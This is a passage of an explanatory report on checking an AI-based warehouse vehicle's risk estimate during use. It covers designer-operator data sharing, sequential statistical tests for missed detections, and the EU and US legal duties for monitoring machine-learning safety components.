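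Machine-readable descriptions would let software compare these records with the designer's assumptions. *Towards Safety-Based Digital Twins* describes a database structure that combines hazards, environmental features, safety functions and sensor models for workplaces that people share with robots. In such a database, software could use a new entry for "direct sun" to find the sensors that sunlight affects and the hazards those sensors guard against.

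The digital dependability identities described earlier go further because they include the safety argument. Adler and Feth, from Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, explain that a machine could check the assumptions in the argument and treat its protection as insufficient if too many were doubtful. A format alone will not be enough because, as they also point out, this idea conflicts with traditional standards in industrial automation, where engineers commonly safeguard a dangerous machine with dedicated protective devices, mainly sensors.

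Different readers also need different amounts of detail. Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators to follow the indicators during use, while regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries of the violations and the response to each. The designer's engineers need the recordings themselves because they cannot retrain a model on a summary.

### How little feedback reaches machine designers

Conventional machinery has had this problem for decades. *Proposal of a Model to Enhance Safety of Machinery during Operation* (Hamdavi Mohammad Pure, 2021), a master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, reviews research on why machines still injure people. Several of the studies describe a gap between the workplace designers imagine and the one where the machine is used. One finds that designers and users communicate little or not at all about accidents. Others find that designers pay too little attention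 to why workers bypass guards, and that users modify machines without a new risk assessment. Designers may never hear about these modifications.

This evidence is qualitative, so it shows that the exchange works badly but not what share of incidents designers hear about. The studies also mostly concern conventional machines without a data connection, so the exchange might work better for a fleet of connected vehicles.

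The thesis also cites Chinniah's analysis of 106 machinery accidents in Quebec. Only about 20% happened during normal production, while about 35% happened during maintenance, 31% while workers dealt with disturbances such as jams, and 12% during set-up. Bypassed safeguards and easy access to moving parts were among the main causes. This suggests that designers are missing information about work outside normal production. For the warehouse vehicle, hours of automatic driving are therefore a poor measure of exposure on their own. The operator should also record how often people clear a jam, clean the camera or move the vehicle by hand.

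Hamdavi Mohammad Pure proposes connecting machines to a shared online platform where users and designers would exchange safety data. The thesis illustrates the idea with a scenario for a machine that makes plastic bags. It explains what the two sides could exchange, but doesn't test whether they would do so or whether accidents would decline.

A data connection doesn't ensure that people exchange the right information. Communication remained a central difficulty in Schubert and colleagues' joint research project, and it was often unclear who needed which information, even though the partners were working on the same vehicles. A designer and a warehouse company will probably find communication harder, because they have separate interests and perhaps only a sales contract in common. Schubert and colleagues recommend appointing coordinators to bring together the safety engineers, the system's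 architects and the experts on each function, and to document what each measurement means and why somebody needs it.

### Secrecy, surveillance, liability and cost

Both companies have reasons to withhold records. A log of every trip shows how much the warehouse ships and when, and a list of the camera model's weaknesses would interest the designer's competitors. Totals for each situation reveal less. The designer needs to know about 400 misses in 2,000 encounters near a sunlit door, but not the floor plan. However, totals are useful only if somebody chose the right categories. If the form had offered only "indoors" and "outdoors", encounters near the loading door would have been counted with all the other indoor ones. The operator should therefore also share a small sample of recordings, under a confidentiality agreement or through a neutral organisation that combines data from several companies.

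The recordings also show workers, including who takes the shortcut through aisle seven and who was looking at a phone. If managers use them for discipline, staff have good reason to cover the lens. The vehicle can immediately delete all images except the random samples and those around a scanner stop. The operator can blur faces and agree with workers' representatives that nobody will use the recordings to judge performance. Blurring may remove the hood or mask that caused the model to miss somebody, so the designer may need the original images in a few cases, under strict access rules.

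Fear of liability discourages designers and operators from keeping written records. After an accident, an injured worker's lawyer could use the designer's list of weaknesses and the operator's near-miss reports to show that both knew of the danger. Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, is a partial remedy. Pilots in the United States can report incidents confidentially to NASA, which isn't their regulator and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A similar scheme for driverless vehicles could collect near misses, though it wouldn't replace investigations of serious injuries or legally required reports. Records can also protect a company, for instance by showing that it warned its customers within a week.

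Even without such fears, people don't report everything. A warehouse with 30 reported near misses may be safer than one with three, because its staff may report a larger share of them. Automatic logs can be used to check this. If two sites each log 200 scanner stops for people, but staff report 20 near misses at one and two at the other, the second site is probably under-reporting. Staff also have more reason to report near misses if they hear what changed as a result of earlier reports.

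Cost is hardest on small firms, which often have no safety specialist, as Hamdavi Mohammad Pure notes. Sampling can reduce the work. Suppose the 500 missed people are among 3,000 scanner stops and a reviewer needs one minute for each stop. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. A random sample of 300 stops would take five hours and contain about 50 missed people, from which the reviewer could estimate with 95% confidence that the total is between roughly 380 and 620. The miss rate would then be between 1.9% and 3.1%, above the 1% found in the tests. About 40 of the 50 people in the sample would have been near the loading door.

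## Testing whether the original risk estimate still holds

A review of 300 scanner stops showed that the camera model misses more people in use than it did in tests before sale. The scanner keeps encountering people, so the operator will want to repeat the comparison often, perhaps every day. Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed to be repeated as new data comes in.

### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

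A significance test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of raising a false alarm if the operator runs it once. If the operator tests each day's warehouse encounters separately, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the operator tests all the data collected so far each day, the chance grows more slowly because the tests share data, but it still grows with every test.

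In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested an ordinary confidence bound with a permitted error of 10% on random sequences whose true average never changed. The error stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of sequences with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

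One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all the tests, for instance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. By the 30th day, the test gets only about 1/1,500 of the total, so only very strong evidence can trigger it. This correction is also stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between successive tests.

### An upper bound from testing and a lower bound from use

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two bounds instead. Before the vehicle goes into use, the designer calculates an upper bound U on the miss rate from the test results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for averages, gives

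U = test miss rate + √(ln(1/δ₁) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test encounters and δ₁ is the accepted probability that the true rate is higher than U. The formula works for any error measure between 0 and 1, but it is loose when errors are rare. For 10 misses in 1,000 encounters and a δ₁ of 2.5%, it gives a U of 5.3%, while the exact binomial bound, which applies to yes-or-no results, gives 1.8%.

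The lower bound L on the miss rate in use has to stay valid however often somebody looks at it. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the miss rate is higher than some value m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after t encounters has

W(m) = (1 + λ(z₁ − m)) × (1 + λ(z₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λ(zₜ − m))

Each z is 1 if the model missed the person and 0 if it detected them. The gambler may change the bet size, λ, over time but must choose it before each encounter. If the true miss rate is m or less, the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ₂ is then at most δ₂. This bound covers all encounters together, so daily checks are permissible. Values of m for which the wealth has reached 1/δ₂ are too low to be credible, and L is the lowest remaining value.

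The software raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase that the designer considers harmless. A false alarm can occur only if U is below the true rate under test conditions or L at some point rises above the true rate in use, so the chance of ever raising one is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

This version of L assumes that the miss rate in use is constant. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound for a rate that drifts, which must be computed numerically. This bound applies to the average rate since the start and requires only that the encounters are independent.

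In tests on image classifiers, the method was set to raise an alarm if the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Among the distortions of handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the frame consistently triggered the alarm. When artificial fog was added to photographs, only the densest fog consistently did. The method thus did not flag visible changes that did little harm, though a detector of unfamiliar images might have.

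### An alarm after 40 encounters

If the warehouse sets the tolerance at 3.2 percentage points, the threshold is 1.8% + 3.2% = 5%, the limit derived earlier from the accepted rate of injuries. With δ₁ and δ₂ both at 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

L passes 5% when the gambler who bets against m = 5% reaches a wealth of 1/0.025, or 40. If λ is 1/0.95, each miss doubles the wealth and each detection reduces it by about 5%. Near the sunlit loading door, the model misses one person in five. Four detections and a miss multiply the wealth by

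0.947⁴ × 2 ≈ 1.61

The gambler has 28 after seven such rounds and 45 after eight, which triggers the alarm at the 40th encounter. A vehicle that meets two people an hour, one in ten of them near the door, needs 200 hours to collect 40 encounters near the door. Fourteen vehicles at the same site can collect them together in about 14 hours.

A smaller increase takes much longer to detect. Even with the best choice of λ, detection would take about 460 encounters if the miss rate were 8% and about 3,700 if it were 6%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds for a related method that the expected delay is longer when the risk has risen less.

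The operator must also count each area separately, because the miss rate for the whole fleet is 2.5%, at which the gambler steadily loses and never raises an alarm. Each additional count adds another chance of a false alarm, so with 20 areas the operator can divide δ₂ by 20, which raises the required wealth from 40 to 800. The alarm at the door would then come after 75 encounters instead of 40, a fairly short delay in exchange for finding out where the problem is.

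The operator should count encounters rather than camera frames. Otherwise, one person missed in six successive frames would double the gambler's wealth six times, from 1 to 64, and set off the alarm.

### When a good record delays the alarm

The example assumes that the door was a problem from the first day. Suppose instead that the vehicle has 1,000 encounters there with a miss rate of 1%, and then the operator removes a curtain that blocked the sun. The gambler, making the same fixed bet, would have lost almost everything by then and would need about 530 more encounters to reach 40.

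*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by adjusting the bet. The bet is zero while the observed error rate is below the limit, and larger when the rate is clearly above it. A sliding window discards old results. The method also tests the current error rate rather than the average since the start, and it doesn't need independent observations.

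The tests used satellite images, with a model trained on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection, and about 12,000 records of a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wears out. The limit on the error rate and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10% in each test. The method detected violations sooner than the other methods with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A plain running average sometimes reacted earlier, but often before the error rate had passed the limit. A shorter window also reacts faster, but raises more false alarms.

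Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test at every encounter and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. A test that starts when the curtain comes down has no losses from before the change. However, this gives a weaker guarantee, that the average number of encounters before a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which is 20 for a δ of 5%. For an average of at least 20,000, each gambler would have to reach a wealth of 20,000, and the alarm would come 105 encounters after the change.

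### Conformal test martingales

Software can test whether new cases still look like the old ones, instead of testing the error rate. A conformal test martingale scores how strange each case is, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. It then places hypothetical bets that some ranks will turn up more often than others. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the bets have no expected gain, so growing winnings are evidence of a change.

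Software that uses martingales to detect change may react to a harmless change, as a detector of unfamiliar images may. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, these martingales behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting the old cases. When the inputs change, a learned program estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, and the software gives old cases similar to the now more common inputs more weight in the ranking. It raises no alarm if the model performs on the new mix as expected from the weighted old cases. An alarm means either that the inputs have changed too much for this adjustment or that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps distinguish these causes.

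The table gives the average number of observations between a harmful change and the alarm, over 200 runs on each of three datasets. The methods in the two middle columns had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Those in the last two columns allowed one false alarm every 20,000 observations on average.

| Data | WATCH, strict | Podkopaev and Ramdas, strict | WATCH, periodic | Podkopaev and Ramdas, periodic |
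|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the strict rule, but its advantage was much smaller under the periodic rule and disappeared for bicycle hire. Martingales without weights were about as fast as WATCH, so the weights mainly prevent unnecessary alarms.

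The false-alarm guarantee requires correct weights, which the software can only estimate. It also requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases came before. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of earlier versions and later added it as a correction. Warehouse encounters could violate it if drifting dust makes a miss more likely right after another miss. The condition holds automatically under the hypothesis that WATCH tests, because that hypothesis already assumes independent cases.

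### Correct answers that come late or never

All these methods depend on finding out whether the model was right. In the warehouse, a reviewer can usually determine this within days. For a medical device that predicts an illness, it may take years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examined a mental health classifier with an alarm set to sound if precision dropped by more than 5%. When the correct answers were available immediately, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, it never sounded within the simulated period. Monitors that used only the inputs gave occasional alerts, which were unrelated to the size of the decline.

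A sequential test can remain valid when answers arrive late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one such test keeps its guarantee if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. The software processes the answers in the order they arrive and fixes its bet before each batch. But if reviewers postpone unclear recordings, and those contain more misses, the early results look too good.

Some methods use the model's own uncertainty in place of the missing correct answers. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves during use. The alarm went off within 25 steps under severe image noise and stayed silent when the error rate was acceptable. It also detected a classifier that had collapsed into giving the same answer for every image. The method's guarantee assumes that uncertainty separates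 right answers from wrong ones about as well in use as it did in testing, and checking this requires the correct answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that estimates based on a model's confidence typically overrate the model when the relation between inputs and answers changes. These methods face a more basic obstacle in the warehouse vehicle, because its camera model reports no confidence for a person it hasn't detected.

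A small number of correct answers helps. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model judge many cases and use a few reliable answers to correct its bias:

estimated error rate = rate according to the second model + (true rate − second model's rate) on the checked cases

Suppose a second model reviews 1,500 recorded encounters and concludes that the vehicle missed 4% of the people. Staff check another 100 encounters and find five misses, while the second model finds three in the same 100. The corrected estimate is 4% + (5% − 3%), or 6%. The correction works even if the second model is poor, but a good one reduces the random error, so the alarm sounds sooner.

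In their image test, with one checked case for every 15 unchecked ones, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 800 when using the checked cases alone. Schirmer and colleagues' method, which uses no correct answers, raised no alarm, but it was designed for models that adapt, and this model was fixed. In another test, a language model that answers questions passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. These gains are modest, and most of the experiments permitted a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high if someone has to stop and inspect a machine after each alarm.

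How the checked cases are chosen also matters. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a calibrated estimate can stand in for a missing answer if, among cases with the same input and model output, the answer doesn't affect whether it arrives. Scanner stops violate this condition because, when the camera model reports an empty aisle, a stop produces a recording only if something was there. Recordings made at random times meet the condition.

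### CENTRY and its risk budgets

An alarm at the loading door doesn't reveal the cause. The training images may have lacked low sun, an overheated processor may be dropping frames, or an update may have damaged the model. In CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju propose inferring such causes continuously. They treat risk as expected harm and divide it into three parts:

risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from the model

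Each part has its own risk budget. For example, if three parts have budgets of 2 units each, and the estimates are 3 for the data and 1 for each of the others, the total of 5 is within the overall budget of 6. Action is still needed because the data exceed their own budget.

The monitor has access only to the system's inputs and actions. It predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, and updates its estimates of four hidden quantities. One changes quickly and represents the current interaction, while three slower ones represent the risks from data, hardware and model. The software then restricts or reconfigures the component that seems responsible, aiming to keep all three risks within budget over a set period with a chosen probability.

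Banerjee and Raju support the proposal with proofs and an illustrative example. The proofs assume that the estimated probabilities of exceeding a budget are well calibrated and that an effective intervention is available. These assumptions are hard to meet because nobody can observe the three risks directly. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the division is a working convention and that behaviour alone may not identify the cause. For example, a missed person looks the same whether the training images or the processor caused the error. They therefore suggest training the monitor on incidents whose causes investigators have established, but a warehouse operator is unlikely to have many of those.

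### A certified failure rate as the baseline

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how to set the baseline failure rate for a safety monitor. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. A testing tool then creates many disturbed versions of sample images and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each version. It fits a normal distribution to these values to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, and adds a margin for sampling error. If the resulting upper bound is below the limit, the system is certified. During use, the certified rate is the monitor's baseline, and the monitor triggers a fallback when conditions leave the certified range.

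As a proof of concept, they apply the procedure to a camera system for emergency braking. They write that a full validation would require certifying a real system in use and recertifying it after successive updates. In an earlier study, the tool's results differed by less than 1% from exact calculations on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

That accuracy may be adequate for a 5% limit, but the braking example uses an aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years to collect at a million a second. The tool's calculation also assumes a normal distribution, and the tool checks that assumption. For language models with random typing errors in their input, the check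 often fails, and the formal guarantee no longer holds.

The total in the braking example weights each condition by how often it occurs, so, like the fleet's average, it can look acceptable even when one place, such as the loading door, is dangerous. To protect the people who work there, the authority would need a separate limit for each condition.

### Rare injuries, near misses and software updates

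Sequential tests work well for missed detections of people because these are common. Serious injuries are far rarer. If the warehouse accepts one per million operating hours and the true rate is ten times as high, a well-chosen bet raises the alarm after about 260,000 hours and two or three serious injuries. If the true rate is only twice the accepted one, the alarm takes about 9.5 million hours, or nearly 1,100 years of driving by one vehicle, and about 19 people are seriously injured by then. Better statistics cannot shorten the delay much because serious injuries are so rare, which is also why test hours without a failure before sale are such weak evidence of safety.

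Operators therefore count near misses or scanner stops instead, but these may not rise and fall with injuries. Suppose an update halves the number of missed people, and the operator responds by raising the speed limit. If the higher speed means that one collision in 20 causes a serious injury, up from one in 100, scanner stops fall by half but serious injuries become two and a half times as frequent. A sequential test on scanner stops would not detect this increase. Confirming that a substitute tracks serious injuries would take many serious injuries, so engineers mostly have to justify the link by explaining how the machine works, and review it whenever the speed, load or safeguards change.

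Each software update also restarts the count. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update. With monthly updates, a single vehicle running day and night has about 144 encounters near the door per version, enough to detect a miss rate of 20% but not one of 8%. Fourteen vehicles together have about 2,000, enough to detect 8% but not 6%. A designer who updates the model every week may never collect enough evidence to notice a moderate increase in the miss rate. The designer can shorten the wait by running each new version on recorded encounters before releasing it, if the recordings include ordinary driving as well as scanner stops.

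## Legal duties and technical standards

A designer that stops checking its risk estimate after the sale risks people's safety and may also break the law, depending on the product, the country and the date. In the European Union, a driverless warehouse vehicle sold in early December 2026 still comes under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no rules on machine learning. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires more assessment during use, but a July 2026 amendment postponed most of those requirements and largely removed machinery from the act.

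### What the AI Act requires after sale

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in a product that an outside body must assess. In the act, the designer is the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer".

Under *Article 9* (European Commission online edition), providers must manage risk continuously over the system's whole life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate them, and take measures until the residual risk is acceptable. These steps resemble the ISO 12100 loop, but providers must also evaluate other risks that show up in field data. Before sale, they must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For the warehouse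 vehicle's camera model, a threshold could be a miss rate of 1%. Article 9 contains no figures and doesn't specify how often the regular reviews must take place.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to automatically record events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to give the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous, and, where relevant, a way to collect and interpret the logs. If the designer knew that the 1% figure doesn't apply in low sun, a warehouse company would learn this from the manual.

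According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system, inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months. That period can be too short for a statistical investigation. One vehicle meets about 144 people a month near the sunlit loading door, so six months of its logs cover about 860 encounters. If nobody has been keeping count, an engineer who later suspects a problem could detect a miss rate of 8% from those logs, but probably not one of 6%.

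Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the act calls post-market monitoring. This monitoring should help providers deal with risks from systems that continue to learn, according to a recital reproduced on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The 400 missed people at the loading door would therefore not trigger a report as long as the scanner stopped the vehicle every time. They would still belong in the provider's own monitoring, so the exchange between operator and designer matters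 more than reports to authorities for catching such a problem early.

### What the digital omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and from a year later for products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. It came just in time, entering into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. These are now the main dates:

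| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed purposes, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as medical devices, and corresponding new requirements for machinery |

Articles 72 and 73 apply from 2 August 2026 because they are in a different chapter of the act, whose starting date the omnibus did not change. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2027 and 2028, so the two articles probably bind hardly anyone yet.

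Older designs can stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the relevant date, it can continue to sell identical units without meeting those rules. For example, a hospital could buy a new diagnostic device in 2031 whose AI has never had to comply, because the first unit went on sale in July 2028. Medical device law would still apply. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which gives the maker a reason to leave the AI unchanged even when field data show that it needs retraining.

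The omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation, but records from different makers may be harder to combine.

### Machinery outside the AI Act

Until July 2026, the high-risk rules were due to apply directly to machinery. The omnibus moved machinery to a second list, alongside road vehicles and tractors, for which the act works mostly through each industry's own law. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

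The Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect:

| Article of the AI Act | Duty | On the list for machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The designer manages risk over the system's whole life | Yes |
| 12 and 19 | The system records events, and the designer keeps the logs it controls | Yes |
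| 13 | The designer tells the operator about the system's limits | Yes |
| 25 | Suppliers of AI components give the designer information and technical access | No |
| 26 | The operator monitors the system and informs the designer | No |
| 72 | The designer collects and analyses field data | Yes |
| 73 | The designer reports serious incidents | Yes |

The absence of Article 26 matters most for runtime assessment. The designer of the warehouse vehicle will have to collect field data, but nothing on the list obliges the warehouse company to supply them, because the Machinery Regulation covers how companies design and sell machines and has few rules for those who use them. Separate workplace safety laws require employers to assess the risks to their workers, but generally not to send the results to the machine's maker. The designer will therefore need a contract with each operator. If it buys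 the camera model from another company, it will probably need a separate contract with that supplier too.

The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. That label depends on the definition of a safety component, which the omnibus changed. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. If the camera model only saves time by slowing the vehicle smoothly before the scanner has to stop it, the designer can argue that the model isn't a safety component. But if the vehicle travels too fast for the scanner to stop it in time, the model clearly is one.

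### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation keeps the steps of the ISO 12100 loop and adds two requirements that matter for AI. The designer must consider machines that work together as a whole, such as a vehicle docked at a conveyor. The assessment must also cover hazards from "self-evolving behaviour", if the designer intends that evolution and can foresee the hazards at the time of sale.

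The regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. Its control system must keep it within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. A vehicle that learned to drive faster down a quiet aisle would breach this requirement if it could no longer stop in time to avoid hitting a person.

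Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems. These records must be available for one year, "exclusively" to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation. A separate log of safety software versions and interventions must cover five years. By contrast, the logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act are explicitly meant for monitoring systems in use. A designer who wants to compare miss rates between warehouses would be safer keeping a separate record for that purpose and agreeing with the operators on how it will be used.

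Self-driving mobile machines must, where relevant, have a remote supervisory function, and they must not run when it is inactive. The function must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. Even under supervision, the machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, which is sensible because people are slow to take over from automated systems.

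An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning before sale. Conventional devices for detecting people, such as the scanner, are on a separate list, and their makers can do the assessment themselves if they follow suitable official standards. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether a model frozen after training needs the outside assessment.

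### The duty to foresee risks

Both laws tie the designer's assessment to foreseeable risks, but runtime assessment is partly a response to risks that designers fail to foresee. If a vehicle braked for a cardboard figure and caused a forklift truck to run into it, an authority would have to decide whether a competent designer should have foreseen the first such accident, though the next designer could hardly call it unforeseeable once a report had been published.

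More risks count as foreseeable as more field data becomes available. A company that collects more data learns of more risks it has to deal with, so it may prefer not to collect it. A legal duty to monitor counters this incentive, because the company can no longer use a lack of data as a defense. That duty will not apply to machinery until 2028. The Machinery Regulation imposes a weaker duty on manufacturers, who must test samples of machines already on the market and keep a register of complaints when the risks justify these measures.

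Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate the additional risks they find in field data, but its paragraph on protective measures refers only to the known and foreseeable risks identified in the first step. Read literally, the article would require a provider to evaluate a newly discovered risk but not to act on it. A more sensible reading is that a risk becomes "known" once somebody discovers it, so the provider has to include it in the next round of the process. Even under this reading, the provider would not address the risk until somebody discovered it.

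The supervisor's alerts under the Machinery Regulation create a different problem, because designers have to build a detector for situations they may never have imagined. They can rely only on general signs that something is wrong, such as an unfamiliar camera image or a scanner stop for something the camera model missed. Neither sign would reveal the cardboard figure, which the camera model classifies as a person with high confidence. An alert for repeated hard braking at the same spot might reveal it, even if nobody had thought of cardboard figures. But the supervisor would learn only that something unusual was happening there, and someone would still have to go and look.

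The regulation addresses unforeseen risks in two further ways. It requires a learning machine to stay within fixed limits, which reduces the harm from behaviour that nobody predicted. Mattiuzzo and colleagues take a similar approach, accepting learned strategies when the rest of the machine keeps the risk under control. Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. A designer may therefore have to fix the vehicle even if nobody could reasonably have predicted the accident.

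### Who may use the machine's data

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The warehouse company is normally the user of the warehouse vehicle, so it can request records of speeds and scanner stops from the designer and pass them to an integrator or a safety consultant. The designer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user, but it can insist on confidentiality measures to protect its trade secrets.

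This helps an operator that wants an independent check of the designer's risk estimate, but the operator may not get everything it needs. The right doesn't generally extend to information a company has derived from the raw data with substantial further work. It covers the vehicle's speed at each moment, but the designer might argue that it doesn't cover a calculated collision risk. An outside engineer would then have to recalculate the risk from the raw records, possibly without knowing how the designer's model works.

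The Data Act determines who may use the data that the vehicle records. It doesn't require the warehouse company to describe near misses or explain why workers take a shortcut, and secrecy, cost and fear of liability still discourage companies from sharing such information.

### Driverless cars and medical devices

Road vehicle rules assign more of the monitoring to manufacturers. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver. Before approval, the authority checks the car, and the manufacturer must show that it has processes to monitor safety-relevant incidents during use, correct gaps and update the vehicles. After approval, the manufacturer reports critical incidents to the authority.

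The United States relies more on reports filed after crashes. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal safety standards don't test how well an automated system drives. In 2021, the road safety agency NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was active during or shortly before impact. A 2025 amendment gave them five days to report the most serious ones. The order doesn't cover near misses. It also doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

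The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed procedure for changes to a learned model. The maker of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application, provided it tests them as agreed. For a model that marks polyps in colonoscopy images, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new camera if the updated model misses no more polyps than before on images from any existing camera.

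The warehouse vehicle's update made the camera model better at the loading door but worse elsewhere. A similar plan, requiring the model to get no worse in any area, would have blocked the update until the designer had solved that problem.

European law has milder versions of this idea. Under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the original one. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned likewise doesn't count as a "substantial modification". If a warehouse company retrained the camera model on its own images and the manufacturer hadn't foreseen or planned this, the company might take on the manufacturer's duties, but only if the change created or increased a risk and required new protective measures.

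### Standards for AI in safety functions

Companies usually turn to technical standards to find out what a general legal duty means in practice. If a European standard is officially "harmonised", authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18228 is intended to support Article 9 of the AI Act, so it is the most likely place for details on continuous risk management. It may also matter for machinery, because the omnibus allows standards written for the AI Act to serve for high-risk AI in machines until the industry has its own standards.

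ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses the engineering problem more directly. It classifies an AI component by how it affects safety and by how well engineers can assure it. In the easiest class, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In the middle class they aren't, but engineers can define the properties the component needs and find other methods to demonstrate them. For the most difficult class, no such methods are known. As in KAN and BAuA's cases, a camera model backed up by the scanner needs much less evidence than one that controls the brakes on its own. The report describes possible methods but doesn't set requirements, which its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to do.

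The German series VDE-AR-E 2842-61 covers the whole development of autonomous systems that use AI and has a separate part on the period after release, so it is a useful guide to organising field observation. But neither this series nor an international technical specification provides the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does, so a company that follows them still has to show that its machine complies with the law.

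### Runtime assessment and approval before sale

Under these laws, an automated runtime assessment cannot replace the assessment required before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to complete the conformity assessment before the machine goes on the market, and the AI Act requires tests by then. The FDA's plans allow later changes, but the agency reviews the plan in advance and the manufacturer has to carry out the tests.

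The assessment software may need its own approval. The Machinery Regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" among its examples of safety components. If a company sells a program that determines when the warehouse vehicle may travel at 3 metres per second, and an error could injure someone, that program is probably a safety component. Its maker would have to assess it before sale, like any other safety component.

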